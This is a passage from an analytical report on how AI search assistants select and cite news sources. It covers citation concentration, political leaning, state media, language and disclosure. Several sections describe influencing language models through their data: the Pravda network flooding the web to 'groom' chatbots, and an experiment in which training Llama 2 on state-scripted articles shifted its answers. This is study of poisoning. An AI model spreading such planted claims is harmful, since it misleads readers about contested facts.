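IPPR's test of 100 news questions is more recent but much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions. IPPR switched off personalisation and analysed more than 2,500 links. It counted only links within the text of an answer, and counted a repeated link once. Tobitt reports that, on average, 34% of each product's links to journalism went to a single brand, which had about four times as many links as the runner-up.

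| October and November 2025 | Top news brand | Share of links to journalism | Share of answers citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 53% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 58% |

Of the assistants compared, ChatGPT relied least on its top brand, The Guardian, when measured by share of links, but most when measured by share of answers. This is probably because ChatGPT linked to more news articles in each answer. Both measures are legitimate, since the share of answers shows how often readers see The Guardian and the share of links shows how much else they see.

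A brand with 34% of the links alone contributes 1,156 to the HHI, so the effective number of outlets can't exceed 8.7 however the other links are divided. Because the experiment used only 100 questions, ChatGPT's 58% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and IPPR calls the experiment small-scale. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* quotes OpenAI's response that ChatGPT "draws from a broad range of publicly available sources". That may well be true even if citations are concentrated, since an assistant can cite hundreds of outlets and still give one of them a quarter of its news links.

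### Citations compared with traffic

Much of this concentration could reflect what people already read. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, estimate that the BBC alone gets 40% of the traffic to British news sites whose owners they could identify. Its share of news links in AI Overviews is almost the same, at 41%. On this rough comparison, AI Overviews didn't give the BBC more prominence than readers do. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC and had a different dominant brand.

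In an October 2026 paper, Carragher and Carley of Carnegie Mellon University compared the concentration of citations with the concentration of traffic, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They took traffic estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb and counts of each outlet's citations by five assistants from Ahrefs, which sells search software. For each country, they divided the HHI of citations by the HHI of traffic for the same outlets. They then repeated the calculation with outlets grouped by owner.

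| Assistant | Ratio by outlet (median country) | Ratio by owner (median country) | Countries where citations were more concentrated, by outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

At these ratios, if a country's traffic were as concentrated as an even split among ten outlets, Grok's citations would be as concentrated as an even split among about eight, and Gemini's among fewer than five. Averaged across the assistants, the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries.

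The assistants' rankings of outlets are more alike than their shared tendency to cite popular outlets would predict. Each assistant's ranking typically had a correlation of 0.51 with a ranking by traffic. The correlation between two assistants' rankings was 0.65, but it would be about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51) if popularity were all they had in common.

Some other factor is leading the assistants to cite the same outlets, but it need not be a shared preference for certain kinds of journalism. All five answered questions from Ahrefs's collection, so they would all tend to cite an outlet that happens to cover the subjects in it. Errors in the traffic estimates would also lower the 0.51, and with it the predicted 0.26. However, Chen and colleagues also found that AI search engines relied on concentrated, shared sources for obscure products and firms.

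Yang's results seem to contradict this, because models from different companies cited rather different outlets. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical proportions, models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. But Yang's measure depends mostly on the few outlets with the biggest shares, while a ranking correlation gives small and large outlets equal weight. Assistants could rank several hundred outlets in broadly the same order and still differ in which one they cite most, as ChatGPT and Perplexity did in IPPR's test.

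Carragher and Carley compared the effect of a real merger on concentration with that of a hypothetical switch to AI Overviews. On 6 October 2026, Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two owners' shares, so combining owners with 20% and 10% would add 400. By this method, the deal raised the US HHI by 9.9%. For the hypothetical switch, they assumed that all traffic from ordinary search passed through AI Overviews and that readers visited outlets in proportion to the overviews' citations. In that scenario, the US HHI rose by 33.3% and the median country's by 26.3%.

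### How much the comparison can bear

Citing fewer outlets per answer concentrates citations, even when the ranking behind them stays the same. Suppose the agency is the best match for 60% of questions about the strike, the national newspaper for 25%, the broadcaster for 10% and the weekly for 5%. If an assistant cites only the best match for each question, the outlets get those same shares of citations, and the HHI is 4,350. If it cites all four every time, each gets 25% and the HHI falls to 2,500. Carragher and Carley accept that, for this reason, some of the gap between citations and traffic may be unavoidable.

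The number of links can't be the whole explanation, because assistants that cite similar numbers of sites differ widely in how concentrated their citations are. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) counted an average of 15.0 sites per Chinese-language overview from Baidu and 18.6 per overview from Google. Baidu's top site had 27.1% of the total, while Google's had 6.6%. The number of links also doesn't explain why Gemini's citations are the most concentrated of the five assistants in Carragher and Carley's study. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned an average of 9.7 sources per question, slightly more than AI Overviews.

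Small samples create a similar problem. If a country's true HHI is 2,000, a random sample of n citations will on average give

2,000 + (10,000 − 2,000) / n

which comes to 2,160 for 50 citations and 2,800 for ten. This could inflate the ratios for small countries, though probably not for the United States, where Ahrefs has far more data.

The choice of questions is a bigger worry. Ahrefs takes them from "People Also Ask", the box of related questions in Google's results, and most are in English. Outlets that publish mainly in English had 40.1% of the traffic in the dataset but 61.9% of the citations. In a country where most people read news in another language, these questions would lead the assistants to cite an English-language daily much more often than questions in the local language would. When Carragher and Carley kept only English-facing outlets, citations were still more concentrated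 than traffic in 14 of 16 countries, so language isn't the main cause.

They also checked their results against the AI Search Arena data, where about 40% of questions aren't in English. The ratios by outlet ranged from 1.60 to 1.76, but they covered only 13 to 31 countries, depending on the model. Yang used the same dataset, so it shouldn't count as a third independent source.

Neither check accounts for the kind of question being asked. Many people visit a news site to see what happened today, whereas "People Also Ask" probably contains many questions whose answers rarely change. An outlet with good explainers on mortgages could get many citations from such questions even if assistants don't favour it for news.

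The forecast for the United States also assumes that traffic follows citations, and the best evidence on actual visits casts doubt on this. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked American desktop users from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, against 31.1% of Google searches. Across all households, the visits that ChatGPT did produce were less concentrated among websites than Google's, apparently because different households went to different specialist sites. The study covers websites of all kinds and dates from ChatGPT search's first months, so the pattern for news could be different.

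AI Overviews also don't appear for many searches. Grossman and colleagues got one for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries, but for only 8.1% of trending queries, which would include many news searches. The 33% is best read as what would happen in an extreme case, and Carragher and Carley treat their AI results as hypotheses for later studies to test.

Concentrated citations could affect what people learn even if no one clicks through to the sources, because someone who reads only the answer about the strike still gets the agency's version of it.

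### Whether ordinary search is any better

Carragher and Carley compare citations with all visits to news sites, including visits by people who type in the address or open an app. A comparison with ordinary search would be more relevant to anyone deciding between Google's links and a chatbot.

Across the web as a whole, ordinary search seems to rely on the biggest sites more than AI search does. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that Wikipedia appeared in ordinary Google results for 81% of queries, in AI Overviews for 28%, and in OpenAI's Search GPT answers for 49%. ESPN appeared in Google's results for 43% of sports queries but in 8% of Search GPT's answers. Grossman and colleagues' figures on popular domains show a similar pattern.

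News may be different, but Yang cites audits from 2019 and 2020 which found that Google's search results and news pages also drew heavily on a small number of popular outlets. A proper test would put the same news questions to an assistant and to ordinary search, take the same number of links from each, and compare the HHI of the news outlets. Yang, IPPR, and Carragher and Carley did not include the ordinary search half of that test. Their work supports the claim that some assistants concentrate citations heavily, but not the common claim that AI search is narrower than the search engine it replaces.

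### Why rankings of the most-cited sites disagree

Companies that sell advice on AI search often publish lists of the sites that assistants cite most. The lists contradict each other, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions put to the assistants. In *Answer Bubbles*, Wikipedia appeared in 35% of Search GPT's answers to business questions and 74% of its answers about music. A vendor with clients who sell software and one with clients who sell concert tickets could therefore publish very different but accurate numbers for Wikipedia.

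The choice of questions can even change which assistant's citations look most concentrated. OpenAI's models had the highest Gini coefficient in Yang's data. In *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which tracked four consumer subjects such as sporting goods and telecommunications from January to March 2026, ChatGPT's coefficient was 0.684, well below Google's AI Mode at 0.782 and just above Perplexity at 0.671. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found a combined coefficient of 0.68 for four AI search engines, using 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. These studies also differ in the models and number of sites they cover, so the figures can't show that any company's citations have become more or less concentrated.

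Some lists also count pages that the assistant retrieved or listed but never cited. For ChatGPT, this changes the ranking completely. Going by RESONEO's captures, arXiv would be near the top of a list of retrieved pages but might not appear in a list of citations. Source panels cause the same problem because they can include pages that the answer's text never refers to. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, gives an example. When Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, asked Perplexity how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, the answer had 19 links underneath, but its text referred to three of them.

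Counting citations by domain can overstate or understate how much an answer depends on one outlet's reporting. The domain Google cites most in Yang's data, indiatimes.com, hosts both The Times of India and The Economic Times, so two newspapers are counted as one. Yahoo, Perplexity's second most-cited news domain, republishes much reporting from other organisations. If five sites carry the same agency report on the strike and an assistant cites all five, the HHI will show citations as well spread, although a single newsroom did the reporting.

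### Citing the right outlet for the wrong claim

A citation count also doesn't show whether the cited page supports the sentence beside it. An assistant might choose the regional weekly, the best source on the pay dispute, and then credit it with a figure it never printed. Adding more outlets to the selection wouldn't fix this attribution error.

In the largest study of such errors, which the BBC led for the EBU, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, three times ChatGPT's rate. The study wasn't designed to measure how assistants select outlets, though people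 sometimes cite these figures as evidence that they pick poor ones. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted their blocks for the test. No successor seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's call for rules on AI and news in July 2026, still gave the 2025 results. The most similar work is a new series by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. In its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact says that the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

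## Political leaning, state media, language and local news

A researcher has to score each outlet before saying that an assistant leans left or relies on poor sources. The choice of scoring method can affect the result as much as the citations do.

### What an outlet's score measures

Yang measured political leaning with DomainDemo, a dataset of the links shared by more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts match American voter registration records. An outlet scores near −1 if mostly Democrats share its links and near +1 if mostly Republicans do. Yang treated outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning, outlets above 0.33 as right-leaning and the rest as centre. On a simple scale of this kind, −0.33 would mean about two Democrats sharing an outlet's links for every Republican.

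The score describes an outlet's American audience on one social network, not its articles. It agrees well with other ratings, including those from AllSides, but gives some odd results for foreign outlets. The Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC both count as left-leaning, presumably because the few Americans who share their links tend to be Democrats. The Guardian counts as centre, as do CNN and The New York Times. ChatGPT and Gemini cited The Guardian often in IPPR's test, which many British readers would see as a lean to the left, but Yang's scale would count those citations as centre.

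Yang measured reliability with Hause Lin and colleagues' ratings, which run from 0 to 1, and called outlets above 0.5 high-quality. The ratings cover only 81% of the news citations, so OpenAI's 96.2% for high-quality outlets must be a share of rated citations only. Several of the most-cited unrated outlets publish in Chinese, Spanish or Russian.

As with Vísir in the Icelandic test, neither kind of score can show whether a particular article is fair or correct. If a fringe site reprints an agency's accurate report on the rail strike, the citation still counts as low-quality. *SWARM* (2026) uses the slower method of having human annotators judge each document. They labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages according to whether each supported a Russian propaganda narrative. Scoring by domain is one of the methods the benchmark compares with their labels.

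### The leaning of cited outlets

All the systems in Yang's data could search the web.

| News citations, March to May 2025 | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The table swaps the centre figures that Yang's text gives for Google and Perplexity, because neither company's shares add up to 100% with the figures as written.

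Yang emphasises that left-leaning and centre outlets together received over 98% of citations, but most of those citations went to centre outlets. The imbalance between left and right is more striking, with OpenAI's models citing left-leaning outlets about 48 times as often as right-leaning ones, Google's about 33 times and Perplexity's about 20 times.

The political leaning of the cited outlets, like their quality, did not significantly predict which answer users preferred. Users may not have looked at the links. Yang cites an experiment by Li and Aral in which adding citations raised people's trust in an answer whether or not the citations were valid.

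No audit appears to have repeated this count on the assistants of late 2026, so it's unclear how large the imbalance is now.

### Why right-leaning outlets get so few citations

Yang also ran a regression on 9,098 English-language answers, controlling for the topic and purpose of the question and the user's country. The baseline left-leaning share was still 18.5%, compared with 2.5% for the right-leaning share. Answers to news questions didn't differ significantly from the rest. Yang concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the AI systems rather than from what people ask.

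The regression can't support that much, because all these systems search largely the same web. If right-leaning outlets publish few free articles on a subject, or block crawlers, every assistant will rarely cite those outlets, whatever its designers intended. Most of the questions also weren't political. The technology site TechRadar is among the 20 most-cited outlets for all three companies, and its readers' politics have little bearing on its usefulness to someone choosing a phone.

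The wording of questions could still contribute. A search for "illegal aliens" will match different articles from one for "undocumented migrants", and Yang's topic categories are too broad to distinguish the two. AI Search Arena users may also phrase questions differently from the general public.

Ranking is probably a bigger factor. Audits found that Google's results already leaned left before chatbots could search the web. Yang, Jaidka and Furniturewala put more than 80,000 queries about 11 election-year countries to Google News and to a tool that combined GPT-4o with a news search service. The tool's results leaned left slightly less than those of Google News, but they were less relevant and included more low-quality outlets. A ranking system that rewards reliability could also lean left without considering politics, because some reliability ratings score right-leaning sites lower on average.

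The language model's preferences seem too weak to explain much of the gap. Dai and colleagues measured a lean of about 55 citations to 45 in GPT-4o, which could not produce a 48-to-one ratio from an even supply of left- and right-leaning sources. The two studies define left and right differently, and a model can also favour outlets earlier, when it names the sites to search. But most of the imbalance probably exists before the model chooses from its search results.

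Changing the rating scale would affect the left-leaning figure more than the right-leaning one. A stricter definition of centre might reclassify The New York Times and CNN as left-leaning, but only a very different scale would classify many outlets in this data as right-leaning. To separate the remaining explanations, a researcher would have to record the leaning of the pages each system retrieved as well as the ones it cited.

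### State-controlled outlets and the language of the question

Carragher and Carley also checked whether assistants favour state media. They grouped outlets using State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. They then compared each group's share of citations with its share of a country's news traffic.

The assistants showed no preference for state-controlled outlets when answering Ahrefs's mostly English questions. In the median country, these outlets' share of citations ranged from 0.50 times their share of traffic for Copilot to 0.99 times for Grok. The ratios were lower for public-service broadcasters, from 0.01 for Gemini to 0.69 for Grok, but this covers only 15 countries, and some broadcasters, like the BBC, block crawlers.

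The result changed when people asked in their own country's language. In the AI Search Arena data, assistants answering such questions cited the country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. The gap arose because commercial outlets received only 0.61 times the share of citations that their traffic predicted, while state-controlled outlets received almost exactly the predicted share (1.01 times). Paywalls and crawler blocks on commercial sites might account for some of the commercial outlets' shortfall.

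The data are thin outside a few countries. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that outlets received the citations their traffic predicted.

| Questions in the national language | Citations to the country's outlets | Of these, to state-controlled outlets | Ratio, state-controlled | Ratio, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 233 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| China | 689 | 158 | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 625 | 16 | 3.46 | 0.57 |
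| Brazil | 258 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Czechia | 55 | 11 | 5.69 | 0.17 |
| Ukraine | 45 | 1 | 87.43 | 0.00 |

Russia and China supplied 391 of the 426 state-media citations in the ten countries that Carragher and Carley list. Even in Russia, state outlets got fewer citations than their traffic predicted. Ukraine's enormous ratio comes from a single citation. A separate test of ten countries, counting each once, found no significant preference. Carragher and Carley acknowledge that statistical claims based on the Arena data are hard to defend.

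The language of the question made a clearer difference. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to these outlets when people asked in the national language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media. But people who write in Russian probably also ask about different things, so a cleaner test would put the same questions in both languages.

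### State media in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, did ask the same questions in both languages, but they measured the opinions in the models' answers instead of the citations. They were studying the effects of training, so the models didn't use search. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%.

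Some of that difference could reflect how Chinese speakers in general write about China, so Waight and colleagues looked for a more direct link to the state by searching the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that overlapped heavily with articles the government had scripted or circulated through an official app. They found it in 1.64% of documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked every state outlet would still leave most of this text in the dataset.

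The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. The original model's answer described China as an autocracy, while the answer from the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles contradicted that description.

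The pattern also appeared in a comparison of 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of the local language. The less free a country's media, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in that language compared with English. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the experiment's results.

Messing, one of the researchers, notes that the original tests took place in 2023 and 2024. He reports that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates, which shows that they have memorized more of the text, not that they are more biased. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. It found state-aligned framing in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones, with a similar shift across model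 families.

Training could lead an assistant to cite state media, since the model writes the search queries and sometimes names the sites to search. The evidence above doesn't show that it does, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Publishers that block crawlers may be increasing the share of state-controlled media in the text available to AI systems. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a family of public training datasets. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among English-language state-media pages, the share from outlets under state editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump, from around 60%, began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute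 that fall to publishers opting out of crawling.

State media of all kinds made up only about 0.2% of the English pages, so the 93% is less alarming than it looks. The "controlled" label is also broad, covering China's Xinhua as well as Al Jazeera and, since a 2025 reclassification, Voice of America.

State media can supply a large share of the web pages in smaller languages. They supplied 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. The state media pages in Māori (6.8%) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%) all came from independent broadcasters, so a large share isn't always sinister.

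Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model reads state media before it answers. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied articles from a fixed collection instead of live search. Reading Wikipedia made the English answers agree more often with Wikipedia's account in seven of eight setups. Reading state media reduced agreement in eight of 16 setups and increased it in two. The models' answers varied most across languages when they read only one claimant's English-language state media, which is written for foreign readers. Pooling all the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages, but no closer to Wikipedia's.

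### The Pravda network and data voids

The best-known claim about propaganda in chatbots concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers without producing anything original. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. They argued that the network is really aimed at AI systems, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

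*Don't ask ChatGPT* (Danshyna, 2025) reports that the audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories. The chatbots debunked the stories in 48% of answers and gave no answer in 18%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda sites.

NewsGuard asked only about false stories it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to produce disinformation, so the 33% doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda. Sadeghi told DW that innocent questions also produced false information, though less often than malign ones.

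Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, they entered 13 English prompts into the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave almost all the answers that cited Pravda, while Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers.

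They argue that the cause is data voids, subjects on which reliable coverage is scarce. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard, and five repeated very specific claims, found only in Pravda stories, about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from these ten prompts. The other three prompts concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had already debunked, so the assistants had plenty of better pages to cite.

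The results are good evidence that someone asking an ordinary question about the war was unlikely to see Pravda cited, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce citations across all kinds of prompts. But a network that wanted to influence search results with little effort would target subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the pattern they found. They acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. Both explanations may often apply to the same citation, with grooming describing the network's motive and the data void describing its opportunity.

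Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, only four used it to support a false claim. About a third of the others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda site more credit than it deserves.

Newer tests have found more citations of Russian sources, but they count different outlets. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) is an October 2025 investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 prompts in five languages about the war. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, including some that the EU has banned. Some of the prompts were biased and others neutral. Citing state media can also be proper, for instance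 as the source for what the Kremlin said.

In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers had again found assistants citing Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions. There is no good estimate of how often current models do this in ordinary use.

Developers can exclude such sites from training data by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded EU-sanctioned domains, including the Pravda network. They also filtered out Russian text on topics on which Russian law suppresses dissenting views. But a claim from an excluded site can still reach a model through Wikipedia, which developers are unlikely to block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have used Pravda sites as sources.

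### Canadian news in English and French

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), from McGill University, is the most detailed audit of one country's press. It consists of two very different tests, both run through developer interfaces on 27 and 28 February 2026. The larger test ran with search off, so it did not measure how assistants choose sources, although people often quote it as if it did.

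In that test, the researchers asked a cheap model and a flagship model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 2,267 Canadian stories, 1,511 in English and 756 in French. For stories from before a model's training ended, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge of the event, and 92% of those mentioned no source.

When the models did mention outlets, they mostly named well-known free ones. They named CBC News as a source 238 times, The Globe and Mail 93 times, the Toronto Star ten times and the Montreal Gazette once. Grok accounted for 95% of these mentions. Models also recommended outlets for further reading 6,845 times, mostly when Claude didn't have the answer, and CBC was again the most common. The Journal de Montréal, one of Quebec's most widely read papers, was named or recommended 48 times in total. Regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver hardly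 appeared.

This shows which names the models associate with Canadian news, but not which articles they would find or cite in a search. The test was also unlikely to turn up regional papers, because Bridgman and Owen took their stories from national outlets' social media posts and kept only the three biggest each day, two in English and one in French. A local paper might be the best source on a council's budget even if a model doesn't name it for a story about a federal election.

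Bridgman and Owen call French-language journalism "doubly disadvantaged" because models absorb it and rarely credit it. But the lack of credit was about the same in both languages: 81% of answers about French stories and 82% of answers about English ones named no source. French-language outlets appeared in only 10% of answers about French stories, though this is less striking given how few answers named any source.

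The smaller test, run with search on, used the four companies' cheaper models and 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven outlets. When the researchers asked a general question about an article's subject, the answers covered some of the article's distinctive reporting 70% of the time for free outlets and 64% for paywalled ones. With 240 answers in one group and 320 in the other, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Most of these answers covered the reporting only in part.

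Paywalls seem to have made little difference because the same news was usually free somewhere else. Some models also cited paywalled URLs and reproduced long passages, but Bridgman and Owen couldn't tell whether the models had got past the paywall or found a stored copy.

Readers often couldn't tell where the reporting came from. For these general questions, Gemini linked to a Canadian news site in 69% of answers, Claude in 66%, Grok in 45% and ChatGPT in 29%. ChatGPT included a link in over 90% of answers, but often to Wikipedia, a news agency or an American outlet. The models named the original outlet in the text of 1% to 16% of answers. When the researchers named the outlet in the question and asked for sources, this share rose to between 74% and 97%.

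The researchers also tried five of the articles in the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Neither found the one from Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, and both found a French-language news agency's story only through copies in English. Two articles are weak evidence, but Yang cites a study with a similar result. Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai asked Microsoft's Copilot the same questions in five languages before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, and Copilot relied heavily on British and American outlets in every language.

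Local papers can lose credit in a similar way. The Toronto Star had reported the cancellation of a condo project at a shopping mall, but Claude credited the facts to Toronto Life, which was free to read. Readers still get the facts as long as another outlet has repeated the story. If only the regional weekly has the details of the rail operator's pay offer, and the assistant can't read it, the operator's press release may be the only source left. This is also a data void, even if nobody has planted propaganda. None of these audits tested stories that only one local outlet had reported.

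## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Developers publish very little about how their assistants select sources, so auditors have to infer the rules from the answers. Google and Microsoft describe their ranking in the most detail, but mostly for their ordinary search engines, where EU law has required such descriptions since 2020. The newer companies tell website owners how to get into the index but say much less about how their systems choose among indexed pages.

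| Company | Where results come from | Ranking factors named | Instructions about sources | Control over sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside search providers and its own crawler | "Multiple factors" | Unpublished, though outsiders have extracted some | Users can ask for a named source |
| Google | Google's Search index | Words of the query, relevance and usability of pages, expertise of sources, location and settings | General principles only | Users can choose preferred sources |
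| Microsoft | Bing | For Bing: relevance, quality, user engagement, freshness, location, loading speed | None known | Developers can name sites for their own agents |
| Perplexity | Its own index | None known | None known | Developers can filter domains |
| Anthropic | Brave Search, on a 2025 list of subcontractors | None known | Claude's main app prompts, though the 2025 versions omitted the search tool's | Developers can filter domains |
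| xAI | The web and posts on X | None known | Grok's prompts, on GitHub since May 2025 | Developers can filter domains |

The entries for Bing's ranking factors and Anthropic's supplier date from 2025, and either company may have made changes since.

Even the fuller accounts give no numbers. Google explains that the weight of each factor depends on the query, so freshness counts for more on current news than on dictionary definitions. This could tell the editor of the regional weekly that a report on the rail strike should be recent, but not whether its score halves in a week or a year. OpenAI adds only that placement isn't guaranteed. It links to the privacy policies of its outside search providers, so users can find out who may receive their queries, but not which provider supplied the results behind an answer.

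Some of the disclosures are also hard to check. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, overviews present information "backed up by top web results". Yet in Kirsten and colleagues' comparison, about half the domains in an average overview were missing from the top ten results. Query expansion could explain the gap, but users can't check this because Google doesn't show them a full list of the extra queries.

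### What the companies say about payment

Google says it never accepts payment to include a page in search results or to rank it higher. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers can't shape, rank or alter its answers.

Both promises concern money that a website or advertiser pays to the company, but in a licensing agreement the AI company pays the publisher. Google or OpenAI could therefore rank its licensees higher and still keep its promise as worded, though there's no good evidence that either does so. OpenAI's page on ads doesn't mention publisher licences, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT’s Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* notes that OpenAI's crawler page doesn't specify what the agreements include. The most direct statement still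 seems to be Adam Fry's remark in 2024 that partners wouldn't automatically get higher priority.

None of the six companies appears to mark a citation as coming from a publisher it pays. Google does use several other labels, including one for preferred sources and a "Highly Cited" badge in search results for articles that many other stories have cited.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* describes another label, which marks links from a reader's own news subscriptions. Readers still cannot see which publishers Google pays.

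OpenAI gives publishers more detailed instructions than it gives readers. *Publishers and Developers* says that if a publisher blocks the search crawler, OpenAI may still learn a page's address elsewhere and show its link and title in Atlas, its web browser. To prevent this, the publisher must add a "noindex" tag to the page and let the crawler in to read it. In tests published by RESONEO, Jérôme Salomon found pages with this tag in ChatGPT's page cache. This doesn't prove that OpenAI breaks its promise not to show the link, because Salomon tested whether it stores the page.

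### The label that disappeared in July 2026

Until 21 July 2026, anyone who knew how to inspect the data reaching their browser could see which engine had supplied each ChatGPT search result. The engine's name was in a field called result_source, which OpenAI had never presented as a public disclosure.

RESONEO was collecting answers when the field disappeared. Of its 1,249 answers, 760 carried the label, the last of them on 21 July. From the next day, none did. In the same change, OpenAI replaced readable traces of Google Shopping in ChatGPT's product listings with the word "deprecated".

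The label had let outsiders correct each other. For example, a reader in Italy captured data from a free account that showed small Italian sites coming through OpenAI's index. Suganthan then reran the tests and, on 14 July, withdrew the original claim about smaller sites in the index, Search Engine Journal reports. A week later, neither of them could have used a label to settle the question.

Researchers now have to infer which engine supplied a result from its form. While the labels still existed, RESONEO found that 99.9% of snippets longer than 195 characters came from OpenAI's index, so length is a good clue for now. But OpenAI could change its snippet length at any time, and nobody outside the company could recalibrate the method without labels. The August figures on how free and paid modes divide their searches between OpenAI's index and Google must rest on such inference, so they're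 less reliable than the July ones.

The data also no longer identifies the pages ChatGPT opens unless the answer cites them. If ChatGPT opens an article about the strike and then discards it, the data contains no record of that. Researchers therefore can't repeat RESONEO's comparison of how often ChatGPT cites the pages it opens.

OpenAI's reason for removing the field is unknown. RESONEO notes that the removal came two days after Google's complaint against SerpApi was dismissed, but doesn't offer the timing as an explanation. OpenAI may have wanted to hide its suppliers, or its engineers may have been tidying up.

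Outsiders can still read some of ChatGPT's settings, which RESONEO archives daily from the site's public code. The archive holds about 577 on-off switches, but their names are scrambled, so outsiders can see that an experiment exists but not what it does. About 159 other groups of settings have readable values. OpenAI's developer interface still supplied crawl dates and word limits when RESONEO tested it, though OpenAI doesn't document these fields and could withdraw them as well.

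### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

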